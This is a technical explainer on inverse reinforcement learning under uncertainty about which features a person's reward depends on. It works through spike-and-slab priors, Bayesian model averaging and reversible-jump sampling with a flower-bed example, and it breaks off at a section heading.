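# Uncertainty over which features a human's reward depends on in inverse reward learning

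## What does a learner not know when it does not know which features matter?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. An observer, usually a computer program, records a person's choices, assumes the person was roughly pursuing a goal, and looks for one that explains the choices. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than the objective is to write down. The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a route-choice model with 360 million parameters. It uses 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery.

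Most methods start from a list of features that somebody has drawn up, and the program learns how much each one counts. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation, such as distance to a person, that the goal may depend on. But the list can be wrong. Some features may not count at all, others may need to be built from simpler measurements, and the one the human cares about most may be missing. A program that allows for these errors has a harder problem than one that only learns how much each listed feature counts.

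### States, rewards and weights

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a world that changes step by step while someone acts in it. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner searches for the policy with the highest value under a given reward, while in inverse reinforcement learning it infers the reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the inverse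 problem to machine learning.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the reward a form that much later work has kept:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a feature, and each w is a weight, a number that sets how much and in which direction the feature changes the reward. Their example was highway driving, with features for having just hit another car or being in the middle lane. They noted that both of them could drive competently but neither could confidently have written down the reward. To score a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, one adds up each feature across the states and applies the same weights to the totals.

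Abbeel and Ng assumed the features were known. This assumption is important because, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), accuracy is sensitive to the choice of features, which must capture everything the expert cares about and distinguish those things from one another. The reward structure consists of which features enter the reward and how many, but not their weights.

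### Choices with noise in them

People don't always take the best option, so the observer needs a model of how they slip. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). With two options A and B this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The rationality parameter β sets how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. If A is better by one unit of reward, the person picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. When actions have long-run consequences, the formula replaces the reward with the total reward the person can expect from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards.

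Only the product of the rationality parameter β and the weights appears in the formula, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the result unchanged. An observer therefore has to fix the scale somehow. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treated β as another unknown with its own probability distribution.

Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists assume that the person always picks the best option, but that part of what makes it best is visible to the person and hidden from the observer. The noise then represents what the observer failed to measure. Unlike the reading that people make mistakes, this one puts some missing features inside the error term. It works only if the hidden part varies independently from one choice to the next, but a feature that someone forgot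 to list will often recur.

### A robot and a flower bed

Suppose a delivery robot watches a person walk to the same door eight times. Each time, the person can take either of two equally long routes, one of which crosses a flower bed. The person goes around the bed on seven walks and crosses it on the other.

Give the robot two features: the length of the route, and a marker that equals 1 if the route crosses the bed and 0 if it does not. Call the weight on the marker w. The lengths are the same, so they cancel when the two rewards are subtracted, and the eight choices carry no information at all about how much the person minds walking further. What remains is

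P(goes round) = 1 / (1 + exp(βw))

There are two candidate structures. In the first, the bed does not matter, so w is exactly zero and the person goes round with probability 1/2 on every occasion. In the second, the bed matters and w can be any nonzero number. With β = 1, a weight of −1 gives a 0.73 probability of going round, a weight of −2 gives 0.88, and a weight of about −1.95 reproduces the observed seven in eight. The second structure also includes positive weights, which describe a person who likes walking through flowers. At w = +1, the probability of going round falls to 0.27.

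Seven out of eight looks like a preference, but a person with no preference will sometimes produce it by chance. To weigh one structure against the other, the learner needs prior beliefs about how likely each structure is and about how large w would be if the bed did matter.

### Bayesian inference over rewards

Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme example: if every state and action earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with whatever the person did. More data of the same kind will not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays ambiguous even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

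In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to stop looking for a single answer and keep a probability distribution over rewards. The observer starts with a prior P(R), which records how plausible each reward is before any observation. The choice model supplies the likelihood P(D | R), the probability of the observed behaviour D if R were the true reward. They assumed that the expert's policy does not change over time, so the likelihood of a series of actions is the product of the likelihoods of the single actions. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

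P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

The denominator is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir avoided it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move step by step through the space of rewards and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. These methods need only ratios of probabilities, in which the denominator cancels. Planning still requires computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original method may have to work out optimal behaviour again for each reward it visits, thousands of times over. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation somewhat by re-solving the problem only when a step changed which policy was best.

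They tested the method on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, and it came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They also proved that the policy that minimises the expected loss in value is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. Under that criterion, the spread of the posterior does not affect the policy, so a nearly certain learner and a very uncertain one will behave identically if their posterior mean rewards are the same.

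### Four things to be unsure about

Bayesian inference can handle any uncertainty included in the prior, so the choice of prior matters a great deal. The most familiar case is uncertainty about the weights of known features. The robot assumes that the reward depends on the flower bed and estimates whether its weight w is nearer −1 or −2. Almost all Bayesian work on rewards addresses this case. Ramachandran and Amir's version, which has a separate unknown number for each state, is equivalent to a linear reward with one feature per state.

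A learner may also not know which of the listed features have a nonzero weight. Each of k features is either in or out, which makes 2ᵏ possible structures, or 1,024 for ten features and about a million for twenty. Abbeel and Ng created this situation in one of their experiments. They divided a grid into 64 regions, with one feature per region, and set each region's weight to zero with probability 0.9. They ran their algorithm with all 64 features and again with only those whose weights were not zero, so in the second run the algorithm did not have to infer the structure. An observer of real people is not given the structure, and 64 features allow roughly 18 billion billion possibilities.

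The problem is harder when features have to be built from simpler ones, because the number of possible features is then unknown. For example, the person might avoid the bed only when the soil is wet and someone is at the window, which is a single feature made from three measurements. Five yes-or-no measurements can define more than four billion different yes-or-no features. That is too many to list, so a method must construct candidates as it goes and decide when to stop. MMPBoost, which the project page of *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses for comparison, first fits a reward to the features it receives and then trains classifiers on those features to produce new ones.

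Finally, a feature may be neither on the list nor constructible from anything on it. If the person goes round because of a wasps' nest that the robot's sensors cannot detect, no combination of the length and flower-bed features can represent the reason. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes any finite list as a truncation of an infinite collection of possible features, and allows for a robot that starts with an empty list. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list reliance on carefully hand-crafted features as one of the main drawbacks of the original Bayesian approach. Bayes' theorem alone cannot add a missing feature, because it only moves probability among the hypotheses that the observer supplied.

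### Why a small weight is not a zero weight

A learner can be uncertain about weights without being uncertain about which features count. Suppose it starts with a normal distribution centred on zero over w, the weight on the bed. If the bed doesn't matter, the data will pull the estimate of w towards zero, but the probability that w is exactly zero will stay at zero however much data the learner sees.

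This is because a continuous prior assigns probability to intervals, through the area under its density p. The probability that w lies within ε of zero is approximately 2ε × p(0). For a standard normal curve, that is 0.8% when ε is 0.01 and 0.08% when ε is 0.001, and it approaches zero as ε does. A single point has no width, so its probability is zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the density by the likelihood, which is never more than 1 for a set of discrete choices, and divides by a constant. The result is another density, so the probability of any single point is still zero. A thousand choices split evenly between the routes would concentrate the posterior near zero, but the probability that w = 0 would remain exactly zero.

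So a robot with a bell-curve prior is certain, before it has watched a single choice, that the flower bed matters, and is unsure only how much and in which direction. The uniform, Gaussian, Laplacian and Beta priors that Ramachandran and Amir discuss all have this property. Under the Laplacian, which has a sharp peak at zero, the single most probable reward may have weights of exactly zero, but the posterior probability of those zeros is still nil. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ask a language model which features are probably irrelevant to a task and tighten a Gaussian around zero for those, which keeps their weights small but never removes a feature.

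The difference between a weight of 0.001 and a weight of zero usually doesn't matter for one feature, but small errors can add up over many features. Suppose there are a hundred irrelevant features, the remaining uncertainty in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and two routes differ by one unit on every feature. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the weight of a feature that matters. A small weight also matters where its feature takes a huge value.

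The direct remedy is a spike-and-slab prior, which puts some probability on exactly w = 0 (the spike) and spreads the rest over other values (the slab). The hypothesis that the bed does not matter then starts with a nonzero probability, which evidence can raise or lower.

### Fitting here and failing there

A reward based on the wrong features can fit the human's choices as well as the correct one. Suppose the flower bed is on the sunny side of the street, and the robot's list of features includes sunshine. "Avoids flower beds" and "avoids the sun" then predict all eight choices equally well. On the next street the bed is in the shade, and a robot that learned to avoid the sun drives through it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a real example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents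 confused running right with getting the coin.

Testing the learned reward on new data from the same source does not reliably reveal the error. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards learned from people's comparisons scored well on held-out examples, but policies trained on them performed badly. The learned rewards even gave these policies higher scores than policies trained on the true reward. Larger datasets largely fixed the problem in one group of tasks but did not help in another.

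Rawat and Rust give the general form of the problem. Take any function h of the state and replace the reward R(s, a) with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. Along any path the added terms cancel in expectation except for one that depends on the starting point, so both rewards produce the same behaviour. The cancellation relies on the old transition probabilities, though. Change those, and R and R′ recommend different things. A short feature list excludes most of these impostors, which is a good argument for short lists, but it excludes the true reward as well if the list leaves out something that counts.

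Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets its distance from a laptop vary. The robot later keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. Its learned reward fits the demonstrations, but the robot can't tell from them whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup.

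## How does a learner average over subsets of a known feature list?

A robot that can't tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop can keep two hypotheses, one in which the reward depends on the laptop and one in which it doesn't. It can then work out how probable each is and use both when it decides what to do. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. Steel explains in *Bayesian Model Averaging* that analysts who ignore uncertainty about the model risk claiming more precision than the data support and making overconfident decisions.

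The simplest version of the problem assumes that the learner starts with a list of every feature that might affect the human's reward and only has to work out which ones do.

### A switch for each feature

Give each of the k features on the list an inclusion indicator z, a switch that equals 1 if the feature enters the reward and 0 if it does not:

R(s) = z₁w₁φ₁(s) + z₂w₂φ₂(s) + … + zₖwₖφₖ(s)

Each setting of the switches is one reward structure. Dance and Paige (2022), in *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes*, give the standard form of the spike-and-slab prior. Each switch is on independently with probability π. The spike fixes a feature's weight at zero if its switch is off, and the weight is drawn from the slab, often a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, if it is on. A structure with m of the k features switched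 on therefore has prior probability πᵐ(1 − π)ᵏ⁻ᵐ. At π = 1/2, all 2ᵏ structures are equally probable.

Some programs use a very narrow normal curve as the spike because it is easier to compute with. But Forte, García-Donato and Steel (2016) note in *Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* that this leaves no posterior distribution over structures, because every structure smaller than the full one has probability zero. The robot is therefore certain again that every feature on its list matters.

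To compare structures, the learner needs the marginal likelihood of each one, which is the probability of the observed behaviour D averaged over that structure's prior on weights:

P(D | z) = ∫ P(D | w, z) p(w | z) dw

Bayes' theorem turns these into posterior probabilities, with the sum running over all 2ᵏ structures:

P(z | D) = P(D | z) P(z) / Σ P(D | z′) P(z′)

The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Multiplying it by the prior odds between the two structures gives the posterior odds.

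With many features, even the most probable structure may have a tiny posterior probability, so it often helps to consider one feature at a time. A feature's posterior inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of the structures that contain it. In a two-feature example from the online textbook chapter *Bayesian model selection and averaging*, the structure with both features has probability 0.59, the one with only the first has 0.39, and the other two have 0.01 each. No structure is close to certain, but the first feature has an inclusion probability of 0.98, and the second has 0.60.

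### Eight walks past a flower bed

In the flower-bed example, the person went around the bed on seven of eight walks. We assume a rationality parameter of 1 and a normal slab with a standard deviation of 2.

If the bed does not matter, each walk has probability 1/2, and the whole sequence has probability (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.0039. This is already the marginal likelihood, because there is no weight to average over.

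If the bed does matter, the probability of the sequence depends on the weight w:

P(D | w) = [1 / (1 + exp(w))]⁷ × [1 / (1 + exp(−w))]

This has to be averaged over the slab. The integral has no neat formula, but a computer can approximate it by evaluating the curve at evenly spaced weights and adding up. Steps of one unit are enough here:

| Weight w | Probability of the eight walks | Slab density at w | Product |
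|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.0001 | 0.176 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0.0039 | 0.199 | 0.00078 |
| −1 | 0.0300 | 0.176 | 0.00528 |
| −2 | 0.0490 | 0.121 | 0.00593 |
| −3 | 0.0338 | 0.065 | 0.00219 |
| −4 | 0.0158 | 0.027 | 0.00043 |
| −5 | 0.0064 | 0.009 | 0.00006 |

The last column adds up to 0.0147, and a finer grid gives the same figure. The Bayes factor in favour of the bed mattering is 0.0147 divided by 1/256, or about 3.8. With even prior odds, the inclusion probability is 3.8 / (1 + 3.8), or about 0.79.

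The best-fitting weight, −1.95, makes the walks 12.6 times as probable as a weight of zero does, but the second structure's marginal likelihood averages over all the weights in its slab. Half of the slab lies on positive weights, which all fit the walks worse than zero and lower the average to 3.8. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises extra features without an explicit term for the number of features. How large the penalty is depends on the width of the slab, which a later section varies.

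The robot has a second feature, route length, so there are four structures. Because the two routes were equally long, adding length to a structure doesn't change its marginal likelihood. Length's inclusion probability therefore stays at its prior value of 1/2, and the bed's stays at 0.79.

### The averaged reward

Averaging over structures gives a single reward function, in which each feature's weight is its inclusion probability times its mean weight when included:

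E[R(s) | D] = Σⱼ P(zⱼ = 1 | D) × E[wⱼ | zⱼ = 1, D] × φⱼ(s)

If the bed matters, the posterior mean of its weight is −1.75. This is already closer to zero than the best-fitting −1.95, because the slab is centred on zero. The spike pulls it in further:

0.79 × (−1.75) + 0.21 × 0 = −1.38

So the robot acts as though crossing the bed carries a penalty of 1.38, which is the mean of its posterior. The posterior gives a 21% chance that the person doesn't care about the bed, about a 78% chance that the person avoids it, and about a 1% chance that the person likes walking through it. Forte and colleagues warn that the mean is not a natural summary of this mixture.

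The mean is still enough for choosing actions, by Ramachandran and Amir's result on expected loss, but to predict what the person will do, a learner should average the predictions instead. Putting the mean, −1.38, into the Boltzmann formula gives an 80% chance that the person goes round the bed next time. Averaging the predictions gives 75%, because the indifferent person goes round only half the time.

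Averaging also can't add information that is missing from both the data and the prior. The walks gave no information about the weight on length, and the slab is symmetric around zero, so the mean of that weight is zero. A robot that maximises the averaged reward would take a detour of any length to avoid the flowers. People nearly always prefer shorter walks, so a sensible designer would put that preference into the prior.

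### When two features fit equally well

Averaging makes more difference when features overlap. Suppose again that the bed is on the sunny side of the street and the robot's list includes sunshine, so that each walk either crosses the bed in the sun or avoids both. Leave out length, and give both features the same slab and a prior inclusion probability of 1/2. The four structures then come out as follows:

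| Structure | Bayes factor against "neither" | Posterior probability | Mean weight on bed | Mean weight on sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Bed only | 3.8 | 0.31 | −1.75 | 0 |
| Sun only | 3.8 | 0.31 | 0 | −1.75 |
| Both | 3.5 | 0.29 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A learner that must pick the most probable structure faces an exact tie between "bed only" and "sun only", so an arbitrary choice determines whether the robot gives any weight to the flowers. Averaging instead gives each feature a weight of −0.84. When both routes are in the shade, the averaging robot goes round the bed. When the bed is in the shade and the way round it is sunny, the two routes get the same averaged reward, which fairly reflects the evidence.

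Forte and colleagues describe another way to pick a single structure, which is to take every feature whose inclusion probability is above 1/2. Bed and sun each have 0.60, so this rule picks "both", the least probable of the three structures that contain any feature. Forte and colleagues also caution that a coefficient can mean different things in different models, as it does in the table. In "bed only", the weight of −1.75 covers everything the person dislikes about that side of the street, while in "both" the bed's weight covers only the bed itself. The averaged weight of −0.84 mixes these two meanings.

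### Choosing one feature set instead

Most methods for selecting reward features return one set and keep no probabilities over the others. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) is a clear example. Its candidate features are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products. With d state variables, there are d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 14 for the four variables of CartPole, a simulated task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright.

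The selection step relies on the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, which is related to the Boltzmann model. It sets the log-probability of a whole trajectory equal to the trajectory's reward minus a constant. If the reward is linear, a feature that matters should help predict how probable a trajectory is. The method estimates how densely the expert's data cover each state, multiplies these densities along each trajectory, and uses the logarithm of the product as the trajectory's label. It then ranks each candidate feature by an F-statistic, which measures how well a straight line in that feature alone predicts the labels. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then fits weights for the top candidates.

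They compared the selected features with four alternatives on three simulated control tasks. Trained programs provided the demonstrations, with 200 trajectories each for Pendulum and CartPole and 100 for Acrobot. The table shows the mean true reward over ten test runs for policies trained on each learned reward. Higher is better, and the last row is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Features used | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
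|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Random subset | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
| Hand-picked | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
| Automatically selected | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| True reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

Selecting features worked much better than using every candidate on CartPole. On the other two tasks it did about as well, though its policies visited states in proportions closer to the expert's. The hand-picked features failed on two of the three tasks, even though the researchers had refined them by trial and error. This is a good reason not to rely on a designer's list.

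*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, added third-order products and moved to four simulated walking and running robots. The learned rewards had between 10 and 20 terms, compared with 609 parameters in the neural-network rewards, and scored higher on all four tasks. Because the list is short, a person can also read and edit the reward. Doubling the coefficient on one velocity term made the simulated cheetah run faster, and halving it made it run slower. But the method scores each candidate feature separately, so a feature that matters only in combination with another can rank low, and the demonstrations again came from programs, not people.

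*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes a method that also returns a single answer but doesn't start from a feature list. It lets the reward change over time and looks for the smallest number of features that can reproduce the observed policy. When several small sets would do equally well, as with the sun and the flowers, the user still sees only one.

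Statisticians have studied whether averaging beats selection in practice much more than reward researchers have. The most relevant test is *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues, 2025), because logistic regression has the same form as a Boltzmann choice between two options. The paper compares 28 methods on simulations built from 11 real datasets. Averaging methods generally did best on most datasets, and the old practice of adding or removing one variable at a time did poorly.

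The exception was data with separation, where some weighted sum of the features predicts every outcome perfectly. On such data, the LASSO and similar methods, which fit one set of weights with a penalty on their size, were the most stable. The study's preregistered plan did not include this split between the two kinds of data, because the researchers had not expected it to matter so much. Separation probably matters for reward learning too, because careful demonstrators will often produce separated data. If the person had gone round the bed on all eight walks, for example, the data would be separated, and the best-fitting weight would be infinitely negative.

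*Bayesian model selection and averaging* also warns that averaging often predicts less accurately than good penalised methods, because a feature with a real but small effect can get a low inclusion probability when data are scarce. Its example is predicting one gene's activity from that of other genes in 262 patients. With 20 candidate genes, ordinary least squares had an R² of 0.46 on held-out patients and averaging had 0.39. With 10,172 candidates, averaging did best of the methods tested, with 0.62 against 0.57 for the LASSO. The most probable model in the average contained 6 genes, while the LASSO kept 159.

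Riha et al. (2026), in *To select or not to select*, go further and argue for keeping every variable under a suitable prior. In their illustrative example, which varies the size of one effect, the full model had the best expected performance over the range they considered, ahead of both selection and averaging. One of the selection rules they tested includes an effect only if its Bayes factor exceeds 6. The flower bed's Bayes factor is 3.8, so a robot following that rule would give the flower bed zero weight and drive through it.

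If an engineer needs a single short list, averaging first seems better. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) found that several common selection criteria overfitted when there were few data relative to the number of variables. The most robust approach was to fit the averaged model and then find a small model that reproduces its predictions. None of these statistical comparisons involved learning a reward, so they are only indirect evidence about which approach would make a robot behave better.

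### How much do irrelevant features cost?

A long list is useful only if the features that don't matter do little harm. Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*, prove a bound on that harm. A learner predicts T choices one after another. After each choice it incurs a loss of −ln(q), where q is the probability it had given to what the person actually did. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of some fixed set of weights w*, which may be the best set in hindsight. If m of the k weights in w* are nonzero, a learner that averages under a spike-and-slab prior has

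regret ≤ |w*|²/(2σ²) + m ln(1/π) + (k − m) ln(1/(1 − π)) + (m/2) ln(1 + Tcσ²/m)

Here |w*|² is the sum of the squared weights, and c is a constant that limits how sharply the log-likelihood can curve. The value used for a choice between two options is c = 1/2.

The third term is the cost of the irrelevant features. If π stays fixed, it grows in proportion to their number. But if π shrinks as the list gets longer, so that the prior probability of no feature mattering stays at some constant p₀, the second and third terms together are at most

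m ln(k/(1 − p₀)) + ln(1/p₀)

The cost is now proportional to the number of relevant features, up to a factor that grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, three of which matter with weights of size 2, and the learner sees 200 two-way choices. With σ = 2 and p₀ = 1/2, the bound is about 32. With π fixed at 1/2, it is about 702, which guarantees nothing, because tossing a coin for every prediction gives a total loss of only 139. Huggins and Tenenbaum's bound for a normal prior with no spike is about 170. A learner may do much better than its bound, but they strongly recommend against fixing π at 1/2 on long lists.

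The theorem assumes that the log-likelihood is smooth enough and that the feature values are scaled so that their squares sum to no more than 1. It doesn't assume that the person follows the model or that any particular process generated the data. The choice probabilities must also depend on the weights through a single weighted sum. This condition holds when a person chooses between two known routes, where the sum runs over the differences between the routes' features. It generally fails in a Markov decision process, where the value of an action depends on what the person would do afterwards, which also changes with the weights.

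The bound also covers only the prediction of choices. In the sun-and-flowers example, a learner could predict every walk on the first street as well as any other learner and still not know what to do on the next street. Huggins and Tenenbaum did not apply their result to learned rewards.

### How many structures can a computer check?

Exact averaging needs the marginal likelihood of every structure, and each extra feature doubles their number. The time this takes depends on how long each one needs:

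| Features | Structures | Time at 1 millisecond each | Time at 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.3 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 2 years |
| 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 25 days | about 4,100 years |

Forte and colleagues put the practical limit at twenty-something features for linear regression, where the marginal likelihood under common priors has a formula or, at worst, requires a one-dimensional integral. Sekulovski and colleagues say the computation can become prohibitive with many more than 25 or 30 features.

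Rewards are harder because Boltzmann choices have no such formula, so the learner has to approximate an integral with one dimension for every included feature. A grid works for one weight but not for fifteen. The usual shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable weights and fits a normal curve around them. For the flower bed, it gives a Bayes factor of about 3.6, close to the correct 3.8, but it is less reliable when there are few data and the posterior is lopsided.

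When actions have long-run consequences, the computer may also have to solve a planning problem for every set of weights it tries, so a minute per structure is a reasonable estimate. Exact averaging is still easy with eight features, but with twenty it is practical only if planning is fast or many machines share the work. With thirty-one, it is infeasible for almost any realistic task.

One way around this is variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that is quick to fit. Dance and Paige's version, built for a flexible kind of regression, ran up to 1,000 times faster than a sampling method and performed about as well. But in a test on gene data in *Bayesian model selection and averaging*, a variational method gave inclusion probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 than sampling did, so it understated the uncertainty that averaging is supposed to preserve.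 The main alternative is to consider only a sample of the structures. A reward learner in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) does this, and infers the number of features along with everything else.

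## How does a learner infer how many features there are?

A learner that samples reward structures has to move between rewards with different numbers of weights, and ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo has no rule for such a move. It proposes a new point and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the posterior density there to the density at the current point. This works when both points have the same number of coordinates. But a reward with no features has a probability, while a reward with a weight of −2 on the flower bed has a probability density, which is a probability per unit of weight. If an engineer rescaled the flower-bed feature so that its weights became ten times as large, the density would fall to a tenth of its value and the probability of the reward with no features would stay the same, so the ratio would depend on the choice of units.

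*Model Choice using Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Hastie and Green, 2011) describes such problems as ones in which the number of unknowns is unknown. Statisticians have had a general method for them since 1995.

### Births and deaths

*Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination* (Green, 1995) introduced reversible-jump sampling, which pairs every move that adds parameters with a move that removes them. For rewards, the simplest pair is a birth, which adds a feature and its weight, and a death, which removes both.

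To set the new weight, a birth draws a random number u and turns it into a weight w. Counting u as a coordinate solves the problem of unequal lengths, because the empty reward together with u has one coordinate, as does the one-feature reward with its single weight w. Dimension matching is the requirement that parameters plus random numbers give the same total on both sides. A smooth one-to-one function must also connect the two sides, so that every birth has exactly one death that undoes it.

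The sampler accepts a birth with probability min(1, A), where

A = likelihood ratio × prior ratio × proposal ratio × Jacobian

The likelihood ratio compares how well the new and old rewards explain the behaviour. The prior ratio compares how plausible they were beforehand, including the prior density of the new weight. The proposal ratio is the probability of attempting the matching death, divided by the product of the probability of attempting this birth and the density of u. The Jacobian measures how much the function from u to w stretches or squeezes distances. A death uses 1/A in place of A. With these acceptance probabilities, the chain jumps from the smaller reward to the larger one as often as it jumps back, and the share of time it spends in each structure estimates that structure's posterior probability.

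Hastie and Green attribute the Jacobian to the sampler choosing the weight indirectly, not to the change in the number of dimensions. If the sampler draws the weight w directly, the Jacobian is 1.

Besides births and deaths, Green describes a move that replaces one value θ with two, θ + u and θ − u, and a reverse move that replaces two values with their average. A reward learner could use the first move to split "flower bed" into "tulips" and "roses" and give them slightly different weights. One weight and one random number, u, become two weights, so the dimensions match, and the Jacobian is 2.

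### One birth at the flower bed

This example uses the same eight walks past the flower bed and the same settings as before, including a normal slab with a standard deviation of 2 and even prior odds on whether the bed matters. The chain is at the empty reward. It always attempts a birth from there and a death from the one-feature reward, with ordinary updates of the weight in between.

Let u come from a standard normal distribution and set w = 2u. If u = −1, the proposed weight w is −2.

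| Factor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0490 / 0.0039 | 12.6 |
| Prior ratio | (1/2 × 0.121) / (1/2) | 0.121 |
| Proposal ratio | 1 / (1 × 0.242) | 4.13 |
| Jacobian | stretch from u to 2u | 2 |

The product is 12.6, so the sampler accepts the proposal. The last three factors multiply to 1 because doubling a standard normal draw gives a draw from the slab. When a sampler proposes new weights from their own prior and attempts births and deaths equally often, the product reduces to the likelihood ratio if the prior odds are equal.

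If the draw had been u = 0.5, the proposed weight would have been +1, which fits the walks badly. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.019, and the sampler would accept about one such proposal in fifty. The sampler accepts a death from a weight of −2 with probability 1/12.6, or about 8%.

About 56% of births succeed, averaged over all the weights that the slab can produce. About 15% of deaths succeed, averaged over the weights the chain visits while the bed is in the reward. The chain therefore spends 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.15) = 0.79 of its time with the bed in the reward, which matches the inclusion probability from the direct calculation. A programmer who forgot the Jacobian would halve A for every birth and double 1/A for every death, and the chain would spend 0.65 of its time with the bed in the reward.

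This method isn't strictly necessary for a fixed list of features. Hastie and Green point out that when leaving out a parameter is the same as setting it to zero, ordinary sampling works if its proposals put some probability on exactly zero, and the resulting algorithm is identical. A spike-and-slab sampler on a known list is therefore already a reversible-jump sampler. The general method becomes useful when the list has no fixed end. Its practical weakness is that it needs good proposals. In *Anchored Reversible Jump Sequential Monte Carlo*, van Assen and Hinne (2026) still treat this as the main obstacle.

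### Features built from yes-or-no measurements

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) applied this kind of sampling to rewards, in a method called BNP-FIRL. "Nonparametric" means that the number of parameters has no fixed limit.

In BNP-FIRL, a person first supplies M atomic features, which are yes-or-no measurements such as "on the flower bed", "the soil is wet" and "someone is at the window". The list has to include everything that might affect the reward, so *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* classes the method as feature selection rather than feature learning.

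The program then builds composite features by joining atomic ones with "and", after negating some of them if necessary. "On the bed, and the soil is wet, and nobody is at the window" is one composite feature. It equals 1 where all three conditions hold and 0 everywhere else. The reward is a weighted sum of K composite features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here K is unknown, and so is the formula behind each φ. Three sets of switches define the formulas:

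- Z has a row for each atomic feature and a column for each composite feature. An entry of 1 puts that atomic feature into that formula.
- U has the same shape and decides whether the atomic feature enters as it is or negated.
- x has one switch per atomic feature. If it is off, the atomic feature drops out of every formula at once.

Each atomic feature can be absent from a formula, present or negated, so M atomic features give 3ᴹ possible formulas. Five measurements give 243, compared with more than four billion if every yes-or-no function of the five were a candidate. The program can still represent any reward that depends on the five measurements, because it can give a separate weight to each of the 32 formulas that mention all five, and each of those picks out one combination. But some simple preferences are clumsy to express. To represent a person who avoids the bed when the soil is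 wet or someone is watching, the program must use two composite features with equal weights: "on the bed, and the soil is wet" and "on the bed, and the soil is not wet, and someone is watching". The "not wet" keeps the penalty from counting twice when the soil is wet and someone is watching.

### The Indian buffet

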